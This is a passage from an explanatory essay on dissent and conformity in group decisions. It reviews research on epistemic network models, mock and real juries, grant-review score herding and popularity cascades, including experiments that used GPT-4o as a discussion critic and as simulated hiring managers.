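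Mann and Helbing ran the model with up to 10,000 factors. With a shared sum, people ignored about 90% of the factors, and the group was right about 65% of the time in the largest version. Spreading people evenly over all the factors raised accuracy to about 80%, and the minority reward raised it to close to 100%.

These figures depend on generous assumptions. The group must be large compared with the number of factors, the factors must be more or less unrelated, and the truth must come out later so that the right people can be paid. A hiring panel, for example, never finds out how the rejected candidate would have done. The scheme also has fewer people to reward as it succeeds, because correct minorities become rare when the group is seldom wrong. In their simulations, Mann and Helbing rescale the payments to keep the average constant.

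The most doubtful assumption is that people always vote according to their evidence. If everyone else is watching exports, an anticonformist who votes against whatever exports indicate will be right one time in eight, and will earn as much as someone who has studied wages. If each wrong forecast brought a fine of a quarter of the prize, the person studying wages would still come out slightly ahead, but the anticonformist would lose money. Without a penalty for being wrong, competition only encourages people to find an opinion that no one else has. Such penalties require forecasts specific enough to be proved false, and the 2022 paper gives political punditry as a field that seldom demands them.

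### Anonymity or visible conviction

Most panels can't pay for accuracy, but they can protect dissenters by hiding their identities. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this with 96 people in Korea. In each group of four, three played senior employees and one played a junior. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one, and the junior's bonus supposedly depended on the seniors.

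Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the language model GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this. Lee and colleagues expected juniors to feel safest when nobody could tell that a person in the group disagreed. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

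| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI argued on its own | AI also passed on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the model made its own arguments, and one said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. When it relayed their views, they felt less safe and more marginalised. They had expected their views to carry more weight this way, but saw the seniors dismiss what the model relayed. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then.

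Each half had only 12 juniors, so the exact ratings are uncertain. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so neither version gave the juniors much more power. A critic can evidently make a dissenter more comfortable without changing what the group decides.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude from the same experiment that anonymity and authenticity are separate, and that a design that provides one may destroy the other. The junior's name was protected, but the seniors did not know that a colleague held the view, or how strongly. They would have learned from an ordinary anonymous note that somebody in the room disagreed, but in a group of four they could probably have guessed who.

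Nemeth's experiments suggest that people reconsider their position when they can see that someone believes the opposite and is willing to say so. Anonymity hides most of the evidence that a dissenter is sincere and willing to speak openly. It also makes it hard for others to ask the dissenter questions or to see that the same person has held the same view throughout, which Moscovici thought essential.

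How much a group loses when dissent is anonymous depends on what the dissenter has to say. The fifth member of the hiring panel could have reported the evasive referee in an unsigned note, because anyone who doubted it could have phoned the referee. The fourth member had only a different impression of the two candidates. Colleagues would want to know who held it, why, and whether it stood up to argument, and the fourth member could not have answered them without risking rejection, as Schachter's deviate did.

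## How persistent disagreement keeps options under test

Unlike the hiring panel, which meets only once, many groups face the same choice repeatedly, and what they choose determines what they can learn. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug no longer sees whether patients recover on it, and a company that stops hiring from one university never finds out how its later graduates would have done. Such groups can go wrong even when their members share all their evidence and agree on what it means, because they stop producing the kind of evidence that could prove them wrong. This differs from an information cascade, in which people have evidence that others can't see.

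Medical researchers made a mistake of this kind about stomach ulcers. From the 1870s, some suspected bacteria, while others blamed acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Palmer found no bacteria living in the stomach and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. The study convinced almost everybody, and research on the bacterial theory nearly stopped for twenty years. John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, went on treating ulcers with antibiotics, apparently successfully, but could not get the results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

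### Learning by trying

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), studied such groups with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. Researchers can use an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, or a new one, which may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a belief about the new treatment, gives a batch of patients whichever treatment currently looks better, and reports the number of recoveries to the colleagues they are linked to. Everyone then revises their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for adjusting a probability to new evidence, and chooses again. Only people who use the new treatment produce evidence about it, so if it is better but everyone returns to the old one, nobody can discover the mistake.

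A 2010 version of the model describes each belief by a beta distribution, which has two parameters. A doctor with the belief Beta(5, 4) expects the new treatment to work 5 times in 9, or 56% of the time. To update the belief, the doctor adds successes to the first parameter and failures to the second. If the doctor tries the treatment on ten patients and three recover, the belief becomes Beta(8, 11), and the expected success rate falls to 8/19, or 42%. The old treatment is known to work 50% of the time, so the doctor goes back to it.

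The doctor may have been unlucky. If the new treatment really works 60% of the time, four or fewer of ten patients will recover about one time in six, and any of those results would have made this doctor stop. A colleague who held the same belief but had not heard about the ten patients would still be testing the treatment. If all the doctor's colleagues hold similar beliefs and hear about the result, they stop too, and nobody finds out that it was a fluke.

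In Zollman's example, four researchers (A, B, C and D) start with different beliefs about how likely the new treatment is to be the better one. Only C and D put the chance above 50%, so only they test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to point slightly the other way. Each test had a 40% chance of doing so.

| Researcher | Belief before the tests | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
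|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone sees both results, all four beliefs end up below 0.5 and the group abandons the better treatment. If D had not heard about C's test, D would have kept testing it and might have corrected the error.

Suppose the four continue in this way, and each test favours the better treatment 60% of the time. If they share every result, all four eventually abandon the new treatment in 44% of cases. If C and D see only their own results, both abandon it in 30% of cases. But C now gives up two times in three, and A and B never try the treatment. The group needs enough separation that somebody keeps testing, but the others still need to hear the results.

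Zollman simulated groups with different patterns of contact. In a ring, each person hears from two neighbours, and in a complete network everybody hears from everybody. Groups in rings found the better treatment more often than groups in complete networks, but took much longer. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were complete or nearly complete. When only one member of a group of six was still using the new treatment, the chance that nobody would be using it a round later was almost three times as high in a complete network as in the most reliable network.

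### Stubborn members

A stubborn group member can also keep an option under test. A doctor with the belief Beta(50, 40) expects the same 56% success rate as the first doctor but holds that belief much more firmly. After three recoveries in ten patients, the expected rate falls only to 53%, so this doctor keeps using the new treatment. The expected rate would fall below 50% only after three such batches in a row.

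In the 2010 model, groups whose members started with very firm beliefs did best when everyone shared everything. Members needed plenty of evidence to change their minds, which protected them from early bad luck. Groups with both firm beliefs and few links often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that groups need *transient diversity*, meaning differences in belief or practice that last long enough for people to test each option properly, then end.

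The stubborn doctor helps colleagues only by continuing to use the new treatment and reporting the results. A doctor who praised it just as firmly but never used it would give them no results to learn from.

### How hard the question has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of numbers and found that limiting contact helps only when the question is hard. Zollman had set the success rates at 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new one. A researcher who treats 1,000 patients would expect 501 recoveries if the new treatment is better and 499 if it is worse, but chance alone typically shifts the count by about 16.

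In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, the two possibilities differ by 50 recoveries per batch, so a single batch is usually enough to tell them apart. The advantage also shrinks in larger groups, because they collect more data. With Zollman's original rates, rings of 100 people always found the better treatment and complete networks of 100 found it 99.12% of the time. The rings took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete networks.

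Whether to limit contact also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With these rates, a group that wrongly settles on the old treatment loses one recovery in every thousand patients, which hardly justifies almost two thousand extra rounds of disagreement. Limiting contact makes more sense when small batches make the question hard. Rosenstock and colleagues found that smaller batches increased the ring's advantage, since short runs of results mislead people more often.

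They also point out that it is odd to share less information when it is scarce. They would rather have some members keep investigating both options, or have the group set a standard for how much data it needs before dropping one. Either would let people go on testing without hiding results.

Other changes to the model can reverse Zollman's original advice. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which members sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they do this often enough, groups with more links do better. Holman and Bruner found that more links also help when some members are biased and only want to win the others over. *Robustness and idealizations in agent-based models of scientific interaction* (2020) adds criticism between scientists and a reluctance to switch theories, and finds that the effect of contact depends heavily on such details.

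Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that even conformity can make groups more reliable in some contexts, presumably because neighbours who agree can outweigh one person's misleading evidence.

Across these models, the benefit of people trying different options is clearer than the benefit of any particular way of maintaining that variety. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, concludes that variety helps on hard problems but matters little on easy ones, which people can usually solve alone. Individuals may still explore too little because exploring, like breaking a cascade, helps the group but puts the individual at a disadvantage.

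Measures that preserve variety can slow agreement or divide a community into hostile camps. Wu and O'Connor weigh several such measures in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* and warn that a community can also suffer if it doesn't agree quickly on a successful theory. Dionne, Sayama and Yammarino (2013) found a similar trade-off when they simulated managers' discussions in *Diversity and Social Network Structure in Collective Decision Making*. In their simulations, larger groups and more structured networks generally produced better ideas but had more trouble settling on one.

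### What people do when they search together

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) gave groups of people a search problem in which they guessed numbers, received scores, and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Mason and colleagues reported in a 2005 conference paper that when there was a single best number and scores rose steadily towards it, groups found it fastest if everybody saw everyone's guesses and scores. On harder problems, according to a press release on Newswise, "small world" groups did better. Their members mostly saw the people next to them, but had a few distant links that let good ideas travel.

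In one of the 2008 experiments, group members tended to settle on similar solutions even though a different one was just as good. They lost no points, but they had stopped looking at part of the problem.

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) gave groups a more complex task, in which people built solutions step by step. Members of fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best, and their solutions soon became alike. Partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group produced. Besides protecting a good option from early bad luck, limiting contact can therefore let people develop several lines of work far enough to combine them.

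Not every experiment has found that sparse networks do better. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 search for the best spot in a complicated landscape of scores, the kind of problem on which sparse networks should have an advantage. The better-connected groups did better because good solutions reached more people. In all these studies, the experimenters varied who could see whom and did not plant a dissenter. The results give some support to keeping several options under consideration, but they can't show that a person who argues for a neglected option would have the same effect.

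### When several options are equally good

In Zollman's model one treatment is better, so a group that stops testing too early may settle on the worse one. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, asked what happens when no option is best. Ten players acted as hiring managers. In each round, each player hired from one of ten groups of job candidates and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Some players saw only their own results, and others saw everyone's.

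The players were simple programs that followed Bayes's rule, copies of the language model GPT-4o, or people. The human experiment had 2,000 participants, who earned bonuses for successful hires. The last column of the table uses entropy, a measure of evenness that is highest when every group of candidates gets the same share of the hires.

| Players | Rounds | Extra successes from sharing, when one group was best | Fall in evenness from sharing, when all groups were equal |
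|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 1,000 | 2.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.75% | 58% |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 49% |

Sharing results helped players find the best group of candidates sooner when there was one. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing did not increase the number of successful hires, but it led players to favour a few groups. GPT-4o players who shared results gave about 80% of their hires to a single group, while those who worked alone gave each group between 5% and 15%. When people shared results, one group received more than half of the final-round hires in over 78% of the games. A little early luck made one group look better to everyone, and players then hired too few people from the other groups to discover that they were just as good.

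Gao and Bai later added a test with 400 people who had experience of recruitment or training in a related field. Kommersant's *Предвзятость при коллективном найме* (2026) describes the results, which appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus. Participants chose interns from ten universities, two of which had equally productive graduates. People who chose alone made 56% of their hires from those two. For people who shared information, the figure was 82.4%, made up of 69.6% from one university and only 12.8% from the other.

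Sharing clearly helped these recruiters find good interns. An employer loses nothing by neglecting one of two equally good universities, so the immediate harm falls on that university's graduates. The employer would begin to lose only if the neglected university improved, because it would hire too few graduates from there to notice the improvement.

In the abstract of their later preprint, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, Gao and Bai attribute the benefit and the bias to the same process. Whether the benefit or the bias appears depends on how clearly the options differ, much as the value of a sparse network does in Zollman's model. In further simulations, the programs spread their hires more evenly if they explored more or started with optimistic beliefs about every group, though some concentration remained. The main experiments compared sharing everything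 with sharing nothing, so they do not show how much one person who kept hiring from the neglected groups would have helped.

### Dividing the work without disagreeing

A community can also test several options on purpose. Philip Kitcher defended this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), arguing that what is reasonable for each scientist may be wasteful for the community.

Suppose ten chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule, and each can use one of two methods. The first has a 60% chance of being the right one, and the second has a 40% chance. Each chemist who uses the right method has a 20% chance of succeeding. If all ten use the first method because it is more promising, the chance that anyone succeeds is 54%. If six use the first and four use the second, it is 68%.

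Chemists who want to win a prize will come close to this division without anyone directing them. When all ten use the first method, each has a 5.4% chance of winning, but the first to switch would have an 8% chance. Switching no longer improves a chemist's chance once seven are on the first method and three on the second, a split that gives the community a 67% chance of success. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture notes, summarises Kitcher as concluding that self-interested, fame-seeking scientists may do more successful science than pure truth-seekers.

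A shared prize did not improve the majority vote of Mann and Helbing's forecasters, but it works for the chemists because only one of them has to succeed. The chemists also don't have to disagree about which method is better. All ten, including the three who use the second method, may think the first is more promising.

### Dissent that gets in the way

Kitcher's argument supports working on an unpopular theory, but other philosophers have asked when this stops being worthwhile. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Miriam Solomon defends dissent only if each rival theory has some empirical success that the others lack, and argues that researchers should then divide their effort according to those successes. The bacterial theory of ulcers met this condition even after 1954, because researchers had seen bacteria in stomachs and some patients had recovered on antibiotics.

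Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) argue that some dissent actively damages research. Their main example is climate scepticism. Scientists have had to spend time answering objections that others had already refuted, and personal attacks have made some of them reluctant to state their conclusions plainly. Biddle and Leuschner list four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful:

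- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), accept that dissent can do this kind of harm but doubt that anyone can reliably identify the harmful cases. Scientists may disagree about the standards themselves, and a dissenter's motives are hard to establish. Efforts to suppress bad dissent may also discourage scientists with good objections. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that a few loud dissenters have less effect on the public.

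Their worry is partly justified. Lykoudis went against the accepted medicine of the time, and officials who wanted to protect patients from a crank had a respectable study to support them. But under Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, going against accepted medicine would not have been enough to condemn Lykoudis, because the dissent must also shift risk from producers to the public.

The models suggest that dissenters are useful when they keep testing the option they defend, report the results, good or bad, and would give it up after enough bad ones. Dissenters are harmful when they make others spend time on doubts that no result would settle, as the biased members in Holman and Bruner's model do when they try only to persuade.

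Even honest testing can go on too long. How long a group should tolerate it depends on how much the next result could change the group's judgement and whom the delay would harm. Re-examining the biopsies with a different stain in 1954 would have cost little and could have spared patients decades of inferior treatment. Another study today of whether bacteria cause ulcers would take money and patients' time, with hardly any chance of changing the answer.

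## What this means for juries, review panels and ratings

A jury hears the evidence once, cannot order another test, and has to combine as many as twelve opinions into one verdict. Grant panels and websites that rank things by users' votes also do this kind of *collective evaluation*, in which several people judge the same case, proposal or product to produce one verdict or score.

### How often a jury's minority wins

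Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel made the best-known count of how juries split on their first ballot in *The American Jury* (1966), using interviews with jurors from 225 trials. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) report in *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206 studies, that the side with the most votes on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation rarely decides the verdict.

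Waters and Hans later found much the same in *A Jury of One*, which analysed questionnaires from jurors in 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Juries with a large majority for conviction on the first vote, such as eight of twelve, convicted 89% of the time, and those with a large majority for acquittal acquitted 87% of the time. Some of the remaining juries never agreed, so the minority won over the majority less often than these figures might suggest.

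But many juries talk before they vote. In an experiment by Reid Hastie and colleagues, 28% of mock juries voted at once, 35% went through the evidence first, and the rest did something in between. Some jurors may already have changed sides by the time of a late first ballot. Researchers can avoid this by asking jurors for their views before deliberation. The table gives results that Devine and colleagues pooled for juries of six, most of them mock juries.

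| Views before deliberation | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 guilty, 1 not guilty | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 guilty, 2 not guilty | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 guilty, 3 not guilty | 447 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 guilty, 4 not guilty | 344 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 guilty, 5 not guilty | 193 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

A lone dissenter in a six-person jury hardly ever won. Two jurors who favoured acquittal won over the other four in 20% of juries, but two who favoured conviction did so in only 3%. This is probably because jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so a minority for acquittal only has to raise one, while a minority for conviction has to remove everyone else's. Hiring panels have no such rule, so these rates don't carry over to them. The rates may not carry over fully to real juries either. Half of Kalven and Zeisel's ten evenly split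 juries convicted, as did 71% of the 24 evenly split juries in a later field study.

None of these counts shows whether the minority was right, because researchers seldom know who was really guilty.

### Jurors who give way

Waters and Hans also asked jurors what verdict they would have reached as a "one-person jury". In 38% of juries, at least one member would have decided differently from the jury as a whole. Of the 351 jurors who disagreed with their majority, 82 held out until the jury hung. The other 269, more than three-quarters, went along with the majority. Among these dissenting jurors, 35% of those who wanted to acquit held out, compared with 12.5% of those who wanted to convict.

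Some jurors may have thought the question asked what they believed before deliberation, in which case their colleagues had simply persuaded them. Over 40% of the dissenters who went along said they had changed their minds while deliberating, compared with about a quarter of the other jurors. These dissenters were also less certain of their votes and said they had less time to express their views. They probably include both people like the fourth member of the hiring panel, who came to doubt a private rating, and people like the fifth, who kept quiet.

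Allies help jurors hold out, as they helped Asch's students. According to *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, Kalven and Zeisel found that even when a hung jury ended with only one or two holdouts, those holdouts had usually had allies on the first ballot. That finding rests on very few juries, but an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori supports it. They formed mock juries of six, split four to two, to decide on a death sentence. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group. These juries never chose death and generally hung, while juries that met as six from the start usually chose death.

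The number of arguments jurors hear can matter, as well as whether a dissenter has an ally. Stasser and colleagues (1984) set up juries with a two-thirds majority and had two members of the majority argue for the minority's verdict. Jurors then changed their minds according to how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not how many people had started on each side. A minority may therefore lose partly because it has fewer people to offer arguments. In another experiment, with three charges, what jurors said mattered most for the first charge, and the researchers thought faction size mainly determined the later votes.

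Jurors may also become harder to persuade over time. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) fitted several mathematical models to final votes and deliberation times from different states. In the model that fitted best, jurors tend to adopt the majority's opinion, but the longer they have held an opinion, the more they resist changing it. The researchers inferred this from the outcomes and did not watch anyone deliberate.

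### What a unanimity rule changes

If four votes out of six are enough for a verdict, a jury that begins four to two could finish before anyone has spoken. Charlan Nemeth tested this in 1977 with groups that began with that split. Devine and colleagues report that groups required to be unanimous disagreed more, showed more emotion and shared more information. When the majority favoured conviction, these groups also took longer and hung more often. In a second study, though, requiring unanimity made no significant difference to verdicts or the length of deliberation.

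Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington reported the most thorough experiment in *Inside the Jury* (1983). Saltzburg (1985) describes its design in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*. The researchers recruited 69 juries of twelve from the jury pools of three Massachusetts courts and showed them all the same filmed murder trial. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes, and a third needed eight. Each juror privately recorded a verdict before deliberating.

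Juries that did not have to be unanimous reached a verdict sooner, as in several other experiments that Devine and colleagues reviewed. They also tend to stop deliberating as soon as they have enough votes, and Hans and colleagues add that they assess the evidence less thoroughly. Jurors who had to be unanimous tended to be more confident that their verdict was correct. That confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, because people also grow more confident just from seeing one another's estimates converge.

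The findings from real juries were milder. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) studied videotapes of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could reach a verdict. The juries generally debated the issues at length. According to ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, Shari Diamond told a meeting of lawyers that it is a misconception that majorities browbeat other jurors. But jurors knew they did not have to persuade everyone, and they sometimes dismissed the views of holdouts whose votes they did not need. The researchers found no sign that these holdouts were irrational or eccentric.

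When a jury outvoted dissenters, both the majority and the dissenters rated it as less thorough and less open-minded than members of unanimous juries rated theirs. Those juries may also have had harder cases, which would make any group less satisfied. But jurors in the majority had no obvious reason to criticize a discussion that had gone their way.

Requiring unanimity means that some juries never reach a verdict. About 6.2% of criminal juries in large American cities hang, and Diamond and colleagues estimate that accepting verdicts backed by five-sixths of jurors would reduce this to 3.6%. Hans and colleagues warn that such a change would do more than remove a few holdouts, because the rule also affects how the other jurors deliberate. American states now require unanimity for criminal convictions, but 27 allow verdicts without it in civil trials, according to the legal website FindLaw.

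### Reviewers who see one another's scores

Jurors deliberate face to face, so when one changes their mind, it is hard to tell whether embarrassment or evidence was the reason. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, removed the embarrassment by having 277 medical school faculty review 47 research proposals online, without knowing who the applicants or other reviewers were. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw a range of scores supposedly from other reviewers and could revise their own. The researchers had invented these scores and randomly set them above or below the reviewer's own, except near the ends of the scale, where there was room on only one side.

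Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of reviews, nearly always by one point and in all but one case towards the invented scores. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers saw only their own score again, none changed it. The competition made its awards from the initial scores, so the changes affected no applicant. If it had used the revised scores, only two of the six winners would still have won. These results overstate the danger in ordinary reviewing, because real colleagues often agree with one another, while the invented ones never agreed with the reviewer.

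It was reasonable for the reviewers to revise their scores. "It's generally good to take other opinions into account," Misha Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education, especially those of serious experts. But an organiser makes a mistake by averaging the revised scores as though they were independent opinions.

Women also revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers revised theirs about 24 points less often than the less cited half. In the estimation groups described earlier, stubborn people tended to be accurate, but highly cited reviewers' first scores were no closer than anyone else's to the average for the same proposal. Closeness to that average is a poor measure of accuracy, but these results provide no reason to give more weight to highly cited reviewers' scores.

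Reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. If five reviewers give one proposal 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another 8, 8, 5, 2 and 2, both average 5. If the extreme scores then move one point towards the middle as often as they did in the experiment, and the 5s stay where they are, the second proposal's expected average falls to 4.84. A bold project that divides reviewers could therefore lose a grant to a safe one that started with the same average.

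*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* covers two grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects in all. It also found that evaluators were more willing to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. This need not be a bias, since one reviewer who notices that a trial would be unsafe should outweigh four who liked the idea. But the evaluators saw only scores, without the reasons for them, and a low score may reflect a fatal flaw or a dislike of the topic.

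### Agreement inside one room

Discussion lets panel members exchange reasons, but it does not guarantee that separate panels will reach the same answer. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017), in *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, had experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health meet in four separate panels to discuss the same set of real applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the four panels agreed less with each other, partly because each worked out its own idea of what a score should mean.

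An applicant can't conclude from one panel's closely matching scores that the experts recognised the proposal's quality, because a second panel could have agreed just as closely on a different score. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues looked at the ratings that 43 reviewers gave 25 applications before discussion. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. With so little initial agreement, any consensus after a meeting must come largely from the discussion.

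Discussion can still make a panel more accurate. Danton and Bushnell (2023), in *Zoom and its Discontents*, cite a study of doctors who met to discuss patients with lung cancer. The doctors' individual estimates of who would survive six months varied widely, and discussion modestly improved the group's estimates. Estimates of survival can later be checked against what happened, but a review panel has no such check on the merit of a proposal that goes unfunded.

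### Ratings that build on earlier ratings

On a public website, thousands of people may rate something after seeing others' ratings. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single early vote in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing site to receive an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or no extra vote. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up if it had received an extra up-vote than if it had received no extra vote. Comments given an extra up-vote also ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

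An extra down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it with up-votes. The grant reviewers, however, kept their harsh scores and lowered their generous ones. Which errors a group corrects evidently depends on the setting. On the news site, users who disagreed with a low rating acted as deviators and made the total more informative, but too few challenged undeserved praise.

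In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let whole markets develop in this way. They invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

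Since all eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, any large difference between them had to come from chance and copying. Popular songs became more popular where people could see the download counts, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another.

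Most music listeners see only one outcome for each song, so they can't see that a hit might have failed under different circumstances. Similarly, an applicant can't see what another panel would have decided.

### Ways of collecting judgements

These findings suggest collecting some judgements before people influence one another. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing an answer down first greatly reduced conformity. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* covered 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers at a machine-learning conference, and randomly varied whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer was asked to open the discussion of a paper. This had no detectable effect on whether the paper was accepted. Every reviewer had already submitted a written review, which may have protected them from the first speaker's influence, as in Deutsch and Gerard's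 experiment, but the trial did not test this.

Speaking order matters more when people have not committed themselves. James Davis and colleagues (1988) had evenly split mock juries of six vote either one at a time or all at once. Juries acquitted 75% of the time when the jurors who favoured acquittal voted first, 61% when those who favoured conviction voted first, and 69% when everyone voted at once. Having the most junior member speak first keeps the chair from setting the direction but gives the junior member some of the same advantage, which a panel can avoid by voting simultaneously.

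A running tally creates another difficulty. If ten votes are enough to convict and nine jurors have voted that way, the next juror can decide whether there is a verdict. *Pivotal voting* (2022) reports that people in this position are more likely to vote for punishment, even after accounting for pressure to conform, so their votes reflect the count as well as the evidence.

Secret polling is a less certain remedy. Kerr and MacCoun found that in close cases, six-person juries hung less often with public polls than with private ones, while twelve-person juries hung more often with public polls.

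The evidence for keeping first votes alongside the final one is mostly indirect. Waters and Hans found hidden disagreement by asking for a juror's own verdict separately from the jury's, and Pier's panels would have looked far more certain than they were if only the final scores had been kept. A form could have a space for "my own impression" and, later, one for "my view after hearing the others". An organiser should generally average the first impressions if people have exchanged only scores, because the later views partly repeat one another. But if people have exchanged facts, the later views contain new information, and comparing them with the first impressions shows how far those facts changed each person's view.

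Organisers should also report how widely scores vary. An average of 5 can come from five lukewarm reviewers or from a panel with two enthusiasts and two opponents. Organisers can use the spread to see where a conversation or another reviewer might change the result, but not to decide which proposal to fund.

### One panel, two procedures

Suppose the five members of the hiring panel each have a private view of how many points ahead the first candidate is. A minus sign means the second candidate is ahead. In the first procedure, they speak in turn, and each states a figure halfway between their own view and the average of the figures already stated. The last column shows the result of using the same rule in reverse order.

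| Member | Private view | Stated, chair first | Stated, chair last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Second | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Third | 0 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Fourth | −2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Fifth | −1 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.2** | **1.3** | **−0.4** |

When a panel's chair speaks first, nobody says that the second candidate is better, and the first wins comfortably. The second candidate wins when the same members, with the same opinions, hear from the chair last. The minutes don't show in either case that the members' private views are almost evenly split.

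The second procedure begins, as suggested earlier for hidden profiles, with members reading one another's notes before anyone chooses a candidate. All five learn that a referee avoided a question about deadlines. Each member then writes down a rating privately, and the chair shows all five ratings at once. Suppose the note has not yet changed anyone's mind and the ratings are those in the second column. Their average is close to zero and they span five points, so the panel can see that it has not agreed. The fourth member has to explain a rating of −2, and someone phones the referee.

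If the referee says that the candidate missed several deadlines, the members might revise their figures to 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. The average would then be −1, and the second candidate would get the job. If the referee had only misheard the question, the first candidate might still win. Either way, the record shows both sets of figures and the telephone call made in between, so a later reader can tell what changed the panel's mind.

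The second procedure takes perhaps half an hour longer. It also can't help if all five members share a mistake, or if nobody noticed the referee's evasion.

### When quick agreement is good enough

Most decisions do not need this much care. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, juries hung in only 2% of cases where the evidence was easy to follow and clearly favoured one side, compared with 10% of close cases. Devine and colleagues find that irrelevant influences, such as pretrial publicity, affect verdicts most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If five people have privately written down the same answer to a clear question, they have little to gain from searching for a dissenter.

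Copying is also reasonable when a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. Someone who wants a song can pick the most downloaded one, stop it after a minute and try another. In Salganik's markets, copying mainly harmed the bands that happened to be neglected and anyone who took the chart as a measure of quality.

Sometimes a group must agree quickly on a hard question, as when doctors decide how to treat an emergency patient. Chahine, Cristancho and colleagues (2017), in *How do small groups make decisions?*, note that hurried groups may choose whatever option comes up first or has the pushiest supporters. Five doctors can guard against this by each writing down a preferred treatment, which takes less than a minute. If they all write the same one, they can begin, and otherwise they know which options to discuss in the time left.

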